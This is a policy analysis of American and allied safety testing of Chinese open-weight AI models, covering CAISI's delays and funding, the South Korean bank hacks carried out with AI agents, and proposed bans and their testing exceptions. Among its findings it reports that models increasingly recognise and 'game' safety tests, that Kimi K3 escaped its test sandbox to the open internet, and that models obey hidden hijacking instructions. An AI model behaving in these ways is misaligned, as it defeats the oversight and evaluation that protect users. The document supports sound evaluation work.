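A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. CAISI first published an evaluation of R1 that September. No ban caused the delay, as CAISI had already run its first test when Commerce barred DeepSeek from staff devices in early 2025. The official is campaigning for more public testing and so has a reason to stress the delay, but the dates fit the account.

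CAISI lost two leaders in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would take over temporarily. CAISI still had no permanent head in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The departures can't have helped with hiring or planning, but they did not visibly slow the tests. The joint report on Kimi K3 came out the same week as news of Fall's resignation.

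Restrictions on publishing matter more. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order. The order, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, created a classified process for measuring the hacking skills of advanced models and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, arguing that businesses need findings like those on DeepSeek's security flaws to avoid unsafe models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*).

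CAISI kept testing during the pause, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. It also kept publishing reports on Chinese models, covering GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in September. Either the pause applied mainly to American models or officials made exceptions. But CAISI seems to have published no report on a Chinese model since the one on GLM-5.3, even though Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in November.

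CAISI did stop publishing one kind of result, its findings on censorship and Communist Party talking points in Chinese models. The administration had told CAISI in its own 2025 AI Action Plan to study both and publish the findings "as appropriate". CAISI included them in its report on Kimi K2 Thinking but not in its report on GLM-5.2. In an August letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the commerce secretary why CAISI had stopped publishing them. No explanation is on record. Others can partly fill this gap, since testing a model with political questions requires no secret knowledge or special hardware. Estonia's foreign intelligence service, for instance, found that R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states.

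CAISI's funding limits how many models it can test. Its regular budget is $10 million a year. Transformer puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Just Security estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a solid testing operation, including regular evaluations of Chinese models.

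| What is missing | Most likely cause | Role of the bans |
|---|---|---|
| Early results on DeepSeek-R1 | Indecision at the Commerce Department | None |
| Recent findings on censorship | A decision not to publish, still unexplained | None, since no ban forbids publishing them |
| Broader tests of Kimi K3 at launch | Moonshot's hosting setup, and weights that were not yet out | None, since the federal order does not name Moonshot |
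| CAISI reports on Alibaba, ByteDance or MiniMax | Probably money and priorities | None under the federal order |
| CAISI reports on DeepSeek models released after July 2026 | Unclear | Possibly large |

The federal order is a plausible cause only in the last row. The bans may still have had effects that were never made public. If a university's lawyers told a professor not to download DeepSeek's weights, nobody would have published that, and no survey appears to have covered it.

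### How much testing is public

Just Security counted five CAISI reports on Chinese models between January 2025 and August 2026, and the report on GLM-5.3 made six. CAISI has become much faster since the first one:

| Model | Release | CAISI's results | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | September 2025 | About eight months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | December 2025 | Weeks |
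| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | May 1, 2026 | A month at most |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | July 8, 2026 (completed) | 22 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | 7 days |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026 | September 17, 2026 | 34 days, or about 20 after the weights came out |

A late test of an open-weight model measures the same weights as an early one, so the delay only reduces warning time. But even three weeks can be a large share of that time. GLM-5.2 was Z.ai's newest model for 59 days, and CAISI needed 22 of them to finish its assessment. A late evaluator of an API-only model may never test the version people were using.

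The six reports cover models from only three developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. None covers Alibaba, even though it has hundreds of open Qwen models.

Governments have run more tests than they have published. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations of models from all countries, according to the Miami Herald, but it had published only three reports on Chinese models. In Britain, UK AISI tested open-weight models released between January and September 2025 and kept the results internal. It did not publish an analysis of how far such models trailed the best closed ones until 2026, and its first assessment devoted to a Chinese model was the joint one of K3 in July. Officials in both countries therefore knew more than the businesses choosing a model did.

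Some Chinese testing is equally hard to use. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, released evaluations of 15 models from three companies. The academy found serious safety and security risks but anonymised most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so readers usually can't tell which Chinese models are risky.

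Developers themselves publish even less. According to *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), an article in China Economic Review, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found published safety results that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them. Only nine of those 31 had a result by launch, and the other 22 got one later. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

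The 31 and 813 models add up to 844, which leaves 13 unaccounted for. These 13 presumably came with some statement about safety but no test result that SemiAnalysis could tie to a specific model.

The survey probably makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is. It goes back to 2021, when few developers published safety tests, and it appears to count every release equally, so a small variant that few people use counts as much as a flagship. Developers may also have tested models privately. Still, nine results by launch in almost six years is very few under any weighting. The problem also extends beyond China. The Future of Life Institute (2025) judged in its *AI Safety Index* that even the best-performing companies lacked independent oversight and that the others were far behind on basic transparency.

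### Businesses use models their hosts have not tested

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that Chinese open-weight models are already in use across the American economy. The committees had spent seven months questioning companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Much of the use is hard to track because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product, and the product's customers may never learn where the model came from.

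Just Security found only one case in which a major American cloud host publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, which was Microsoft's announcement about DeepSeek-R1. Amazon and Google have never made such a claim, and Microsoft now leaves testing such models to its customers. A customer might still assume that a large cloud company has checked the models it offers.

Large customers can run their own tests, and the House committees reviewed internal evaluation records as part of their investigation. A small software firm probably has no one who can measure whether a hidden instruction in an email would hijack its new assistant, so a public report may be its only evidence. Such a firm would want to know what CAISI found in 2025 about how readily DeepSeek's models obeyed hidden instructions before connecting one to its customers' records.

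A late result is also harder to act on. The House committees estimate that replacing a model can take months of work once a company has built products on it. A company that gets the same result before choosing a model can pick a different one with almost no extra work.

### Three months behind, or eight?

Officials want to know how far Chinese models trail American ones because that gap is the time defenders have to prepare. If an American developer shows in January that its closed model can break into a common type of server, and the gap is eight months, companies have until about September to fix their servers before anyone can download a model that does the same. With a gap of three months, they have until April.

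Published estimates of how far foreign models lag range from three to eight months. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May 2026. In July it found GLM-5.2 about level with an American model from the previous December, a gap of six months. In hacking, GLM-5.2 was about level with an American model from February, a gap of four months. UK AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months in hacking. Khanna's August letter gave three to six months after the release of K3. The House committees concluded in November that no one could still assume a safe six-month lead in critical areas such as hacking.

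These estimates disagree partly because they cover different models and skills. A developer can be eight months behind on abstract reasoning and four months behind on hacking. With more tests, evaluators could estimate the lag for each skill, though they still couldn't give one correct number for all of them. A bank's security team mainly needs the estimate for hacking.

More frequent tests would also show whether the gap is shrinking. The fall in UK AISI's estimate since 2025 suggests that it is, but the later figure is based on very few Chinese models, so one unusually strong release can look like a trend.

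### Behaviour that ordinary tests miss

The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. If a model normally leaves such flaws in 20 of every 100 programs, a 50% increase would raise that to 30.

An evaluator who already suspected this could check it with a small test. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% fairly reliably would take about 300 programs written from ordinary requests and another 300 from requests that mention, say, Tibet. But until someone thinks to make this comparison, the effect could go unnoticed for years, even in a model with dozens of published scores, and more tests of the usual kind would not reveal it.

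The effect also matters outside politics. A Tibetan charity that asks R1 to build a membership database could get less secure code than a bakery that makes the same request. Just Security notes that code written by a startup may later end up with a defence contractor.

Another difficulty is that Chinese models have become better at recognising tests. Neo Research, a small laboratory in Singapore, ran models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu through a test developed by Anthropic. The test places a model in invented situations that threaten its goals or continued operation, to see whether it will do something harmful. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising the test to nearly matching American ones within a few months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 recognised it almost 80% of the time. DeepSeek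 V4 Pro's written reasoning included a note that its situation was probably fictional. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) also lists Kimi K2.6 among the models that can detect such tests.

A model may remark that a test scenario looks invented and still do exactly what it would have done anyway. But once a model can tell tests from real use, its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that it will behave well in an office. Clement Neo, the laboratory's founder, called that "a really big problem". It affects tests of conduct more than tests of capability, because a model that builds a working exploit has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test.

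An evaluator with its own copy of an open-weight model can read all of the model's written reasoning, which is how remarks like V4 Pro's are found, and can rewrite the scenario until the remarks stop. Early tests of the older Chinese models, which rarely recognised that they were being tested, would also have given researchers a baseline for comparison, but researchers can still create one because the old weights remain available.

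### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September and early October 2026, someone used AI agents to attack South Korean banks. The attacks exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). Shinhan Bank alone reported about 25,000 affected customers, whose names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits leaked. President Lee Jae Myung concluded that people could now use AI to hack "with ease even without specialized skills".

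CrowdStrike traced the attacks to ARTEX, a free program that a Chinese security engineer had published earlier in the year for people to test their own networks. ARTEX relies on a separate language model to plan the attack and write the commands, and it works with both American and Chinese models. CrowdStrike found that the attacker had mainly connected it to DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, an American model from xAI, in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

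The attacker's identity is less certain. CrowdStrike had "moderate confidence" that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). The evidence included a résumé the attacker had asked Claude to write for a 26-year-old from a city in Guangdong province. The attacker had first entered a birth date that would make the person 19. A man who answered a call to the phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter.

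These breaches are evidence that Chinese open-weight models can help with serious crime, which is what evaluators had been trying to measure. But they do little to show that a lack of testing causes harm, because the models were already known. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published its own scores for GLM-5.3 on two hacking benchmarks and had a selected group of security partners evaluate the model before it released the weights. CAISI's assessment followed, about two weeks before the breaches came to light.

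The main model, V4.1-Flash, is a better candidate for a blind spot, because neither CAISI nor UK AISI seems to have published anything on it, though both had tested V4 Pro. If the attacker used DeepSeek's own API, the most useful test would have been of the filters on that service. It is unclear from press reports how the attacker accessed the model. The US order of July discourages CAISI from running such a test, since it bars the office from paying DeepSeek, but nothing in the order would have stopped a Korean or British evaluator.

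Even a perfect report on V4.1-Flash could have helped only if the banks had read it and repaired their systems in time, because the model would still have been on the attacker's computer. The banks' defences also had problems that testing a model would not fix. In *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*, Park (2026) describes a sector under scrutiny for falling behind. The chairman of the Financial Services Commission, South Korea's financial regulator, admitted that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas".

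South Korea's network separation rules, though a security measure, were one obstacle to better defence. They limit how far financial institutions can use outside AI services, including those that find weak points in their systems. Regulators had been discussing since June whether to relax the rules for this purpose. If a bank had been able to use ARTEX or a similar tool on its own network in August, it might have learned more than from any benchmark score.

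Investigators could better judge how much the missing test of V4.1-Flash mattered by replaying the attack with an older model that evaluators had already described. The test would have added little if the older model could get into the same systems, and would look more important if only V4.1-Flash could. No such comparison is public.

Other targets followed the banks. In late October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reported that a group the company calls Vapor Panda had used ARTEX with a DeepSeek model and another commercial model to attack several high-value targets.

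### What private evaluators have covered

Defenders of open-weight models answer worries about slow governments by saying that anyone can test a model once its weights are public. This is a good reply, and the record partly supports it. A private company found R1's politically triggered flaws, and a private laboratory documented that Chinese models were starting to recognise tests. In August 2026, during a performance test by outside researchers, Kimi K3 escaped its closed test environment and reached the open internet, according to Khanna's letter. The joint government report about three weeks earlier had covered only hacking tests.

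Private testing has also covered MiniMax, a developer that CAISI has not reported on. Holistic AI, a San Francisco company that sells tools for managing AI, ran a broad set of attacks on a MiniMax model, and TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* describes the results as comparable to those of Claude and GPT. This is a reason not to treat "Chinese models" as one group with one level of safety.

State-backed researchers in China have studied a wider range of models. Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 study covered about 20 Chinese and Western models in roughly 100 pages. According to the newsletter Import AI, the study's concerns and results were similar to those of Western researchers.

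Nobody decides who tests what, so evaluators concentrate on models already in the news. Within 11 weeks of its announcement, GLM-5.3 had results from CAISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and Irregular. It had also been ranked on FrontierSWE, a benchmark of difficult software projects, where KrASIA reported that it came second to Claude Fable 5. FrontierSWE measures how well a model writes software, so that ranking is almost no evidence of how safe GLM-5.3 is. Meanwhile, hundreds of the releases in SemiAnalysis's survey may have had no outside safety test.

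Private evaluators also tend to publish what they can sell or what will attract attention. CrowdStrike and Irregular work in computer security and mostly test for it. Often no one is clearly responsible for unglamorous work, such as repeating a test on each minor update.

Private companies can do little to test for some risks. A company without security clearances can count how often a model answers dangerous biology questions, but it may not be able to judge whether the answers would work, and it cannot use classified information about nuclear weapons at all. Anybody can run an open-weight model, but only a few governments can write the right questions to test it for these risks. CAISI's small budget and its trouble with publishing are therefore more serious than one might think from the number of private tests.

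### Why nobody has a credible total

No one has convincingly estimated the harm caused by these gaps in testing. That would require knowing how many organisations use each untested model, what a test would have found, who would have acted on the result, and how much harm that would have prevented. The House committees couldn't establish even the first of these after seven months of investigation. Secret evaluations add to the uncertainty, since the government may understand a model well without having published a report on it.

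The existing figures do not measure the cost of late or missing tests. *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) reports that demand deposits at South Korea's five largest banks fell about 3%, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion, in the 11 days after September 30. The fall is a sign of lost confidence, but it isn't a loss of 20 trillion won, because the customers still have their money. Such deposits also move with paydays and the stock market. Even the true cost of the breaches would not be the same as the cost of a missing test.

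The House committees compare Chinese models with the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress later spent $5 billion to have American carriers replace. More testing could be worth its price even if it only slightly reduced the chance of a similar bill. Raising CAISI's funding from about $15 million to the $60 million that Just Security proposes would cost $45 million a year. The extra tests would pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of another $5 billion bill by 0.9 percentage points, without counting any attacks they helped to prevent.

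Whether earlier tests would help depends on how people respond to the results. A House committee warned about Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but small carriers kept buying their equipment for years because it was cheap and worked.

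## How would proposed bans treat safety testing?

The main bills in Congress against Chinese AI would make tests easier to authorise than the DeepSeek order does. Under the No Adversarial AI Act, an agency could approve its own tests and would only have to give written notice. A Senate bill on DeepSeek would exempt security researchers. Neither bill appears to have become law, and both lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. The Commerce Department can already bar foreign software from the whole American market, and it would decide for itself whether to exempt evaluators.

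### The No Adversarial AI Act

John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Republican and Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, announced the bill on June 25, 2025. Baksh and Friedman reported in *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech* (2025) that it also had a Senate version. SecurityWeek noted at the time that nobody knew how much AI of this kind federal agencies were using.

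The House of Representatives' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) would give the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which also recommended the DeepSeek order, 60 days to list "any artificial intelligence that is produced or developed by a foreign adversary". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would publish the list within 180 days of enactment, and the council would update it at least every 180 days. The owner of a listed product could have it removed by certifying that no foreign adversary made it, if the council verified the claim.

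"Foreign adversary" means China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A "foreign adversary entity" includes any company based in one of those countries and any company at least 20% owned by people or companies based there, so an American startup with a large Chinese investor could qualify. But these definitions apply only to the section on agencies' duties, not to the section that creates the list. Read literally, the list might cover only government-made AI, which would leave out Moonshot. The sponsors clearly wanted to cover private developers, but a court would have to infer that from the rest of the text.

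Within 90 days of enactment, each agency head would have to "review and consider for exclusion and removal" the listed AI. The bill does not require removal, although news reports called it a ban. At a minimum, agencies would have to consider using section 4713 of title 41, which lets them exclude a risky supplier from a purchase. It is unclear how they would use that power against a file they downloaded for free. Commerce could also exclude a listed model from staff computers but not from CAISI's test servers. However, few officials would want to defend keeping a listed Chinese model, so the exceptions would still matter.

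An agency head may approve an exception if "acquiring, obtaining, or using" the AI is necessary for one of these purposes:

- scientifically valid research, a term the bill borrows from a 2002 education law that requires sound design and interpretation
- "evaluation, training, testing, or analysis"
- counterterrorism or counterintelligence
- avoiding harm to mission-critical functions

CAISI's work fits the words "evaluation" and "testing" without any argument. The word "obtaining" also helps, because it plainly includes a free download.

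For CAISI, the commerce secretary, as agency head, would have to give written notice to OMB, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, and the House Oversight Committee. The bill requires only notice, although MeriTalk described it as requiring approval from Congress and OMB. Approval from Congress could take months, while the secretary can send a letter in an afternoon.

The bill's exceptions apply only to exclusions that agencies decide on under the bill itself, so they would not cover the DeepSeek order, which Homeland Security issued under the 2018 act. The sponsors may not have foreseen this gap, since they wrote the bill a year before the order. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, the commerce secretary could approve a test of Kimi K3 but would still need an exception from CISA to test a DeepSeek model. Congress could fix this by extending the testing exception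 to orders under the 2018 act.

### The defence-bill amendment and S. 765

In August 2025 Krishnamoorthi tried to attach the same plan to the annual defence bill. The House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025) has the same list and exceptions, but agencies would repeat their review every 180 days instead of doing it once. Its definitions also apply to the whole text. Repeated review suits AI better because a developer may release several models in a year, and Commerce could use each review to renew its approval for testing.

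The amendment's plan evidently did not become law for the whole government, because in October 2026 the Select Committee on the CCP was still presenting Moolenaar's bill as a step Congress had yet to take. Democrats take over the majority in January, as Dille reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (2026). If the bill has not passed by then, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. It has had Democratic support from the beginning, so the idea could still pass under the new majority.

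S. 765 concerns only DeepSeek. According to the summary on Congress Docket, a website that tracks bills, the bill would give OMB 60 days to write standards requiring agencies to remove the DeepSeek application, or any successor application or service, from their information technology. OMB would consult CISA, the General Services Administration, the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The standards would have to include exceptions for law enforcement, national security and "security researchers". Agencies that rely on an exception would have to develop and document ways to limit the risk.

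Congress used the same exceptions in its 2022 law against TikTok on government devices, and they suit a phone app better than a language model. A CAISI employee who tests whether hidden instructions can hijack DeepSeek is clearly doing security research. A colleague who asks the same model about dangerous viruses probably needs the national security exception instead, and one who measures censorship may not qualify for either. S. 765, however, bans an "application" or "service". As with the 2025 law on intelligence systems, these words probably do not cover a bare file of weights. If they do not, a self-hosted test would need no exception.

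### Testing a model released tomorrow

Suppose DeepSeek and Moonshot publish new weights and CAISI wants to run them on its own servers. The table shows how each rule would apply if it were the only one in force.

| Rule | Who decides on a test | New DeepSeek model | New Moonshot model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek order, in force | CISA, if the agency applied within 60 days of the order | Blocked, unless CAISI already holds a broad exception or CISA accepts a late request | No exception needed |
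| No Adversarial AI Act | The commerce secretary, with written notice | Could start the same day | Could start the same day |
| Defence-bill amendment | The commerce secretary, with written notice | Could start the same day | Could start the same day |
| S. 765 | OMB, in standards written beforehand | Could start at once if the test counts as security research or national security work | The bill does not apply |
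| House chairmen's recommendations | Unclear | Needs a waiver | Needs a waiver |

The DeepSeek order works poorly for future models because an agency had to apply for an exception before the model existed. Both bills avoid this problem because their exceptions cover activities, such as testing, rather than products already in use. An exception for testing works equally well for V5 and for a model from a company unknown to policymakers.

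The advantage of a request to another agency is that someone other than the evaluator checks the plan. CISA's staff know more about isolating a dangerous program than staff at most other agencies, and an agency that approves its own exceptions may approve careless ones. But CISA could provide the same check without requiring a new application for every model, by setting conditions in advance or inspecting the laboratory once a year.

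Under the No Adversarial AI Act, a department's secretary "may" approve an exception but has no deadline for deciding, so the department's evaluators can't start a test the secretary doesn't want. This is a practical worry at Commerce, whose leaders held back CAISI's first results on DeepSeek-R1. S. 765 is safer in this respect because, once OMB has written the exception into its standards, a researcher who meets the conditions shouldn't need a political appointee's signature unless OMB requires one.

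The effect on testing would also depend on whether the council listed individual models or their developers. If it listed models, a new one could stay off the list for up to six months, during which CAISI could test it freely but any other official could also use it. If it listed developers, the restrictions would cover a new model from the first day, and CAISI would need the exception to test it. A secretary could prepare for this by approving all evaluations of listed models on isolated machines in a single decision. The bill's wording doesn't seem to rule that out.

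### What the House chairmen recommended in November

Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, released a report on November 20, 2026, about American companies' use of Chinese models. The Select Committee on the CCP titled its announcement *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). One of the report's 12 recommendations is to bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive critical infrastructure functions, and another is to evaluate Chinese models systematically, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

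These two recommendations conflict unless somebody writes an exception, because a company that tests Kimi K3 for CAISI is using a Chinese model in federal contract work. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the bar would also cover federal systems and would have "a narrow waiver process". The article does not specify who could get a waiver or which agency would grant it. If the process resembled the one in the DeepSeek order, CAISI and its contractors would have the same problem with every Chinese developer that they now have with DeepSeek.

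A contractor could also break such a rule without knowing it. Bot Mutiny relays the chairmen's finding that Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. A testing company that used Cursor to write benchmark code for CAISI would have used a Chinese model for federal work. The chairmen recommend an AI bill of materials, which lists the models and other parts inside a product. With that list, the company could check whether a tool contains a Chinese model.

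A power company might want to run a Chinese model against a copy of its own network to find weak points before a criminal does. The critical infrastructure proposal's rule against Chinese models in "high-risk" functions probably doesn't cover a test on a copy, but a cautious company might not take the chance without an explicit exception, so the proposal needs one.

Systematic evaluation would also have to cover altered models. According to Bot Mutiny, the chairmen report that someone cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. Testing the original model's safeguards reveals little about a copy that has lost them. An exception for testing should therefore let evaluators retrain a banned model as well as run it.

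The chairmen's report is not binding, and both men lose their chairmanships when the majority changes, but some of its ideas have other supporters. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a separate bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, which was moving through Congress in September. The government would have to let someone measure those risks before it could publicise them.

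### Commerce's power to ban foreign technology

Besides controlling exports, the Commerce Department regulates incoming foreign technology under its Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) programme. The programme, based on a 2019 executive order, lets the department prohibit transactions in technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary if it finds an unacceptable risk. The rules count installing and using a product as transactions. Commerce could therefore try to stop a private laboratory from running a Chinese model, even if the laboratory has no federal contract and downloaded the model for free.

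Just Security suggests a narrower approach, with the Commerce Department barring American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs. Self-hosting would still be allowed, but evaluators who neither own nor rent a machine that can run the weights would lose both of their ways to access the models.

Commerce has used the programme in two different ways. One was to ban a single company's products. It did this to Kaspersky in June 2024 because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services and its antivirus software had deep access to customers' computers. As Just Security points out, the ban did not depend on how well the software worked. The department stopped new sales that July and updates at the end of September.

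The Commerce Department's ban on Kaspersky had no general exception for researchers, but it applied to the company and its resellers, so researchers could keep examining installed copies. Without updates, tests of those copies soon measured software that the rest of the world no longer used. The ban also did not cover purely informational services, such as Kaspersky's reports on hackers, which security researchers read. A ban on Moonshot with the same design would let American evaluators keep the weights they already had but might cut them off from the next release.

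The connected-vehicle rule of January 2025 covers a category of technology instead of one company. It prohibits certain communication and automated-driving systems in cars from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. The rule is the better precedent for evaluators. When Commerce proposed it in 2024, it planned a standing authorisation for vehicles used only for display, testing or research and kept off public roads. Carmakers that met those conditions would not have to apply for permission each time. The final rule kept the option of standing authorisations.

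The equivalent for AI would be a standing authorisation for models that run on an isolated machine and serve no customers. Commerce could include it in a rule from the first day, and it would also cover models released later.

Just Security also proposes that test results should determine which models, developers and uses an ICTS rule restricts, because a ban based on published evidence is more likely to survive in court. The rule would then need an exception for testing, because a developer might fix a flaw or introduce a new one in its next model, and Commerce could not keep its restrictions accurate if the rule stopped evaluators from testing new models. The ICTS programme depends on the same emergency-powers law as most sanctions, so that law's exemption for "informational materials" might protect free model weights from a ban.

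### Faster tests, joint tests and more money

Some of the most detailed proposals for more testing come from Daniel Remler, a former State Department official. In *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he asks the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. He also wrote the Just Security article that proposes standing joint tests and $60 million a year for CAISI. The proposals fit together well, but they are one expert's plan, and neither publication gives a detailed budget.

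The 72-hour target is ambitious, since even the quick, hacking-only assessment of Kimi K3 took seven days. Rushed evaluators also make more mistakes and might publish a low score caused by a faulty setup. CAISI could meet the deadline with a short first report on hacking and hijacking and add the slower tests later, as long as it labelled the first results provisional.

It would make more sense to start the 72 hours when a model's weights are released than when the model is announced, except for models that stay API-only. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before the weights came out. If the 72 hours had started then, CAISI would have had to test the model through Z.ai's own service and reveal its questions to the company.

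An exception process that requires another agency to decide each case is unlikely to be completed within three days. The written notice under the No Adversarial AI Act could be, if the secretary had already approved a whole class of tests. If Congress wanted both a ban and a 72-hour assessment, it would therefore have to write the exception first.

Joint tests could partly make up for an inadequate exception for safety testing. If American law kept CAISI from running a new DeepSeek model, UK AISI could run it while CAISI tested the latest Kimi, and the two could publish their results together. An article in Just Security also proposes inviting evaluators from India, the Netherlands, Poland and other countries outside the existing network. Remler wants the State Department to meet monthly with a core group of allies to share information about Chinese AI. Regular meetings could also help allies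 agree on who will test which model.

Remler also recommends that the Energy Department set up a classified programme to attack Chinese models as an adversary might. It would be part of the department's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science. Staff with security clearances could ask the models about nuclear weapons, and they could test DeepSeek's models because the DeepSeek order exempts national security systems. The No Adversarial AI Act does not exempt those systems, so the energy secretary would have to approve the tests under the act's exception. Small businesses would not see the classified results, so the programme could supplement public testing but not replace it.

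The $60 million would pay for a lot of testing if CAISI spent it mainly on staff. Remler counts seven leading Chinese developers. If each released four major models a year and CAISI devoted a third of the money to testing them, it would have about $700,000 for each model. A few weeks of chip use would cost far less than that, so most of the money could pay for staff to write new tests and read through what the models did. CAISI would still need legal permission to test DeepSeek, and even with that permission it would need more staff to cover Alibaba and MiniMax.

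A Just Security article proposes that NIST turn such tests into standards for trustworthy models, covering jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and alignment with a foreign adversary. Cloud companies would adopt the standards voluntarily at first, and federal contracts could later require them. NIST's rules for protecting sensitive government information became a requirement for defence contractors in this way. The article describes all these properties as measurable, but no known test can rule out backdoors.

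### How narrow should a testing exception be?

Supporters of a strict ban have good reasons to distrust broad exceptions, including the risk of data leakage. In 2025 the House select committee concluded that DeepSeek's website and app act as "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering on Americans’ private data", as CyberScoop reported. An official who enters real case files into the chatbot sends them to China, even if the agency calls this a test.

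Offices could also misuse the exception. An office that likes a cheap Chinese model could call its use a pilot "evaluation" and keep extending the pilot. The No Adversarial AI Act makes this easier than it needs to be by using vague terms. Much government work is "analysis", so a budget office that used DeepSeek to analyse spending reports could try to claim the exception. "Training" could mean teaching staff to recognise the model's weaknesses or using its answers to train another model.

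The bill offers some protection against misuse. The use must be "necessary", and a budget office would have difficulty showing that it needed a foreign model to analyse its reports. The two committees that receive the notices could also notice if an agency ran unusually many pilots. But the bill does not require an agency to protect its data during a test or to stop using the model when the test ends. S. 765 is stronger on data protection because agencies would have to document how they limit the risk.

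The leakage argument is also much weaker against tests on downloaded copies, the kind CAISI usually runs, than against tests through a developer's API. An exception could therefore allow self-hosted tests automatically and require approval for API tests, because someone should review the questions before they go to the developer.

A good exception would restrict how evaluators work but let them choose the model. It could require an isolated machine, invented or public data, a log of what the model did, and a ban on using its answers for the agency's ordinary business. These conditions would keep the budget office from using the exception but let CAISI start testing a new DeepSeek model the day it was released.

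Even with these conditions, a copy of the model could contain malicious code that escapes from a badly built test machine. Officials have to weigh that risk against the risk of not testing, because refusing an exception would not keep the model from criminals.
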